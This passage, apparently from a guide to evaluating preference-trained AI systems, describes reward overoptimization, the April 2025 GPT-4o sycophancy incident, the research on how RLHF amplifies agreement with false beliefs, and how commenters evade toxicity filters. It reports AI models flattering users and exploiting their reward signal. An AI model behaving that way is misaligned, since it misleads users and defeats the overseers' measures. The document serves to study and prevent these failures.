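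Forecasts like this can help a developer decide whether to start optimizing but not when to stop, because they cover KL divergences only up to 0.10. Even picking the better of two outputs gives a divergence of 0.19, and Ziegler and colleagues' target for happy stories was 10. In a small training experiment, the gain was also only about half of what ideal optimization would have given at the same divergence.

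### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These errors have occurred in practice. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

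The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training then makes flattery more common.

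Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers and released it.

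The A/B test could not settle the question because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, flattery will raise approval in both training and the test. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no measurements of how much the thumbs data contributed.

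### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when training on preferences makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength *β* agrees more often than the starting model exactly when exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward, is higher on average among the starting model's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones.

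Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. If responses of each kind are otherwise equally good, the reward for agreement is higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With *β* = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2.0), or about 7.4. The policy then agrees 65% of the time, a rise of 45 percentage points, although annotators favoured agreement by only five points over an even split.

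The bias that matters is an average of log-odds, so counting which kind of response usually wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose agreement wins 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten corrections but only 2% against the tenth, which is outstanding. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so mild optimization makes agreement less common.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several outputs made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The 30% to 40% figure depends on the questions and on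 how the researchers produced the responses, so it does not measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

They suspect that bias is worse when the person who asked a question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief in the question. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the scores in PRISM both come from the people who asked the questions. Nobody has tested this yet, but a developer could do so cheaply by having other people rate the same answers.

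Shapira and colleagues propose fixing this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.20 would return agreement to 20%. They prove that the right deduction changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping agreement from rising. However, they did not train a model this way, and the method needs a detector of agreement, which the policy could also learn to exploit.

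Averages over users can hide sycophancy. If half the public supports a policy and half opposes it, a chatbot that agrees with everyone will support it in half of its conversations and match public opinion perfectly. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that this is a failure of pluralism, since no user ever hears another view. In their small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's position without giving good reasons. A developer can check for this by sending the same question three times, with the user stating one view, the opposite view and no view, and seeing how much the answer changes.

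### Why comment filters fail differently

People who post comments can learn to write text that fools a filter's predicted jurors, even though the filter itself writes nothing and so cannot be trained to do this. Someone whose insult is removed may misspell a word, switch to a coded phrase or turn the insult into a joke, then post it again. Suppose a filter catches 90% of abusive comments in a fixed test, and someone tries three versions of an insult. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each version, at least one gets through 27% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but people also learn which tricks work and share them.

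Comments change even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. New slang, events and targets appear, and a harmless phrase can become an insult. The model that predicts jurors' ratings was trained on older comments and has no ratings of the new ones. The jurors' opinions may also change while the stored predictions stay the same. An old test set won't reveal these changes. A developer should regularly draw random samples of live comments, including those the filter has hidden, since people cannot report a comment they never saw.

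### Ask fresh raters

The first check is to show people who supplied no training data the finished model's outputs beside those of the starting model, without saying which is which. The developer should recruit these raters in the same way as the original annotators. If the training annotators prefer the finished model 80% of the time but the new raters prefer it only 65% of the time, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the model has probably learned the first group's habits, and it fails the check.

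New raters given the same instructions can repeat the original raters' mistakes, and they would probably also have approved of the summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' model copied from the source text. Half of the new raters should therefore get more time, the source text and a way to check facts, and some should say a week later whether the answer was useful. If their preference for the finished model disappears after checking or waiting, the original judgments were a poor guide to what people wanted.

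### Measure the error by group and by person

For jury learning, the developer can invite annotators back to rate new comments and compare their ratings with the predictions. The developer should set the error limits beforehand. Suppose the developer will accept a mean absolute error of at most 0.75 points in any group. Forty members of a small group each rate a different set of 20 comments, and the average error is 0.70 points.

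If single errors have a standard deviation of 0.60, treating all 800 ratings as independent gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × 0.60 / √800 = 0.04,

so the error seems to lie between 0.66 and 0.74, and the model passes. But the model may misjudge a person in the same way on every comment. If two errors about the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8.

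The margin becomes 0.04 × √4.8, or about 0.09. The error could be from 0.61 to 0.79, so the test has not shown that the model meets the limit. The developer should treat a result like this as unresolved and should not release the model for that group's use until it has enough data to resolve the question.

If the same 40 people rated 40 comments each, the margin would still be about 0.09. Recruiting about 130 people to rate 20 comments each would reduce it to 0.05. Pandita and colleagues found the same kind of effect in the batches of ratings in the toxicity data.

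A developer who tests 20 groups this way should expect about one false alarm if the model only narrowly meets the limit for all of them, and should use new people to retest any group that fails. The developer should also check errors for individuals, since a good group average can hide a few people whose ratings the model predicts badly. Twenty ratings from one person measure the model's error for that person only to within about a quarter of a point. If many people have larger errors than this noise would produce, and most of them are dissenters within their groups, the model has failed the people that jury learning was supposed to represent.

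### Compare real juries with predicted ones

Small errors in predicting individuals' ratings can add up to a wrong verdict, so the developer should also convene some real juries. Two separate groups of twelve people, each matching the jury composition, rate a sample of comments. The developer works out each group's verdict by the usual rule and compares it with the predicted verdict. The sample should include many comments near the cut-off, where verdicts are most likely to differ.

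Two real juries will not always agree, so a predicted jury should match a real one about as often as another real jury would. If two real juries reach the same verdict on 85% of comments, a predicted jury that matches a real one on 84% is doing about as well as anyone could expect, while one that matches on 70% fails. A predicted jury also fails if its ratings vary much less from juror to juror than real jurors' ratings do.

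A third set of jurors could discuss each comment before rating it. If discussion often reverses the verdict, the predicted votes may be a poor substitute for a jury even if they are accurate.

### Rate the policy's own outputs at intervals

During reinforcement learning, the developer should save versions of the policy at several distances from the starting model and have people compare their outputs. Training has gone too far when the reward model's score keeps rising while people's preference for the new version levels off or falls. The developer should then return to the best earlier version, or collect comparisons on the new outputs and retrain the reward model.

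Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *bd* log *k* to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization but helps less each time.

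Small declines take many comparisons to detect. The developer needs about 750 independent comparisons for each version to measure a fall from 60% to 55% in how often people prefer the policy to the starting model, with a margin of error of five points. Language models can do more frequent checks between these human evaluations, provided that people regularly confirm the models' choices on the latest outputs.

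### Ask again as views change

After release, the developer should repeat the original elicitation on a fixed schedule, and sooner if something happens that might change people's minds. New people should rate some of the old items as well as current ones. If ratings of the old items have changed, people's views or the mix of people giving ratings has changed. If those ratings have stayed the same but the model does worse on current items, the content has changed.

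People contradict themselves even over short periods, so some raters should judge the same items twice within a few weeks to measure this inconsistency. The system is out of date if its error against the new ratings exceeds the limit set at release, or if the new ratings would reverse more verdicts than inconsistency alone would. Developers can then replace members of an adaptive jury, but only after checking that its shared reward functions still cover what people care about. If the system uses one pooled reward, they need to retrain it.

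### Make sure someone can stop it

These checks only help if bad results can stop training or release. Before training begins, the developer should write down which results will stop it, who decides, and how quickly they must act. Annotators need a button for reporting problems with the task itself, which would have helped during the overnight run with the reversed reward. Someone who can pause training should receive those reports at any hour.

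The developer can test whether anyone would catch a faulty training run by deliberately reversing the reward in a short practice run that no users will see. If the run finishes before anyone stops it, the check has failed. The developer should also keep the previous version ready after release and practise restoring it, in case the new model has to be withdrawn. Testers who notice something wrong should have the power to delay a launch, even if they can't yet measure the problem.
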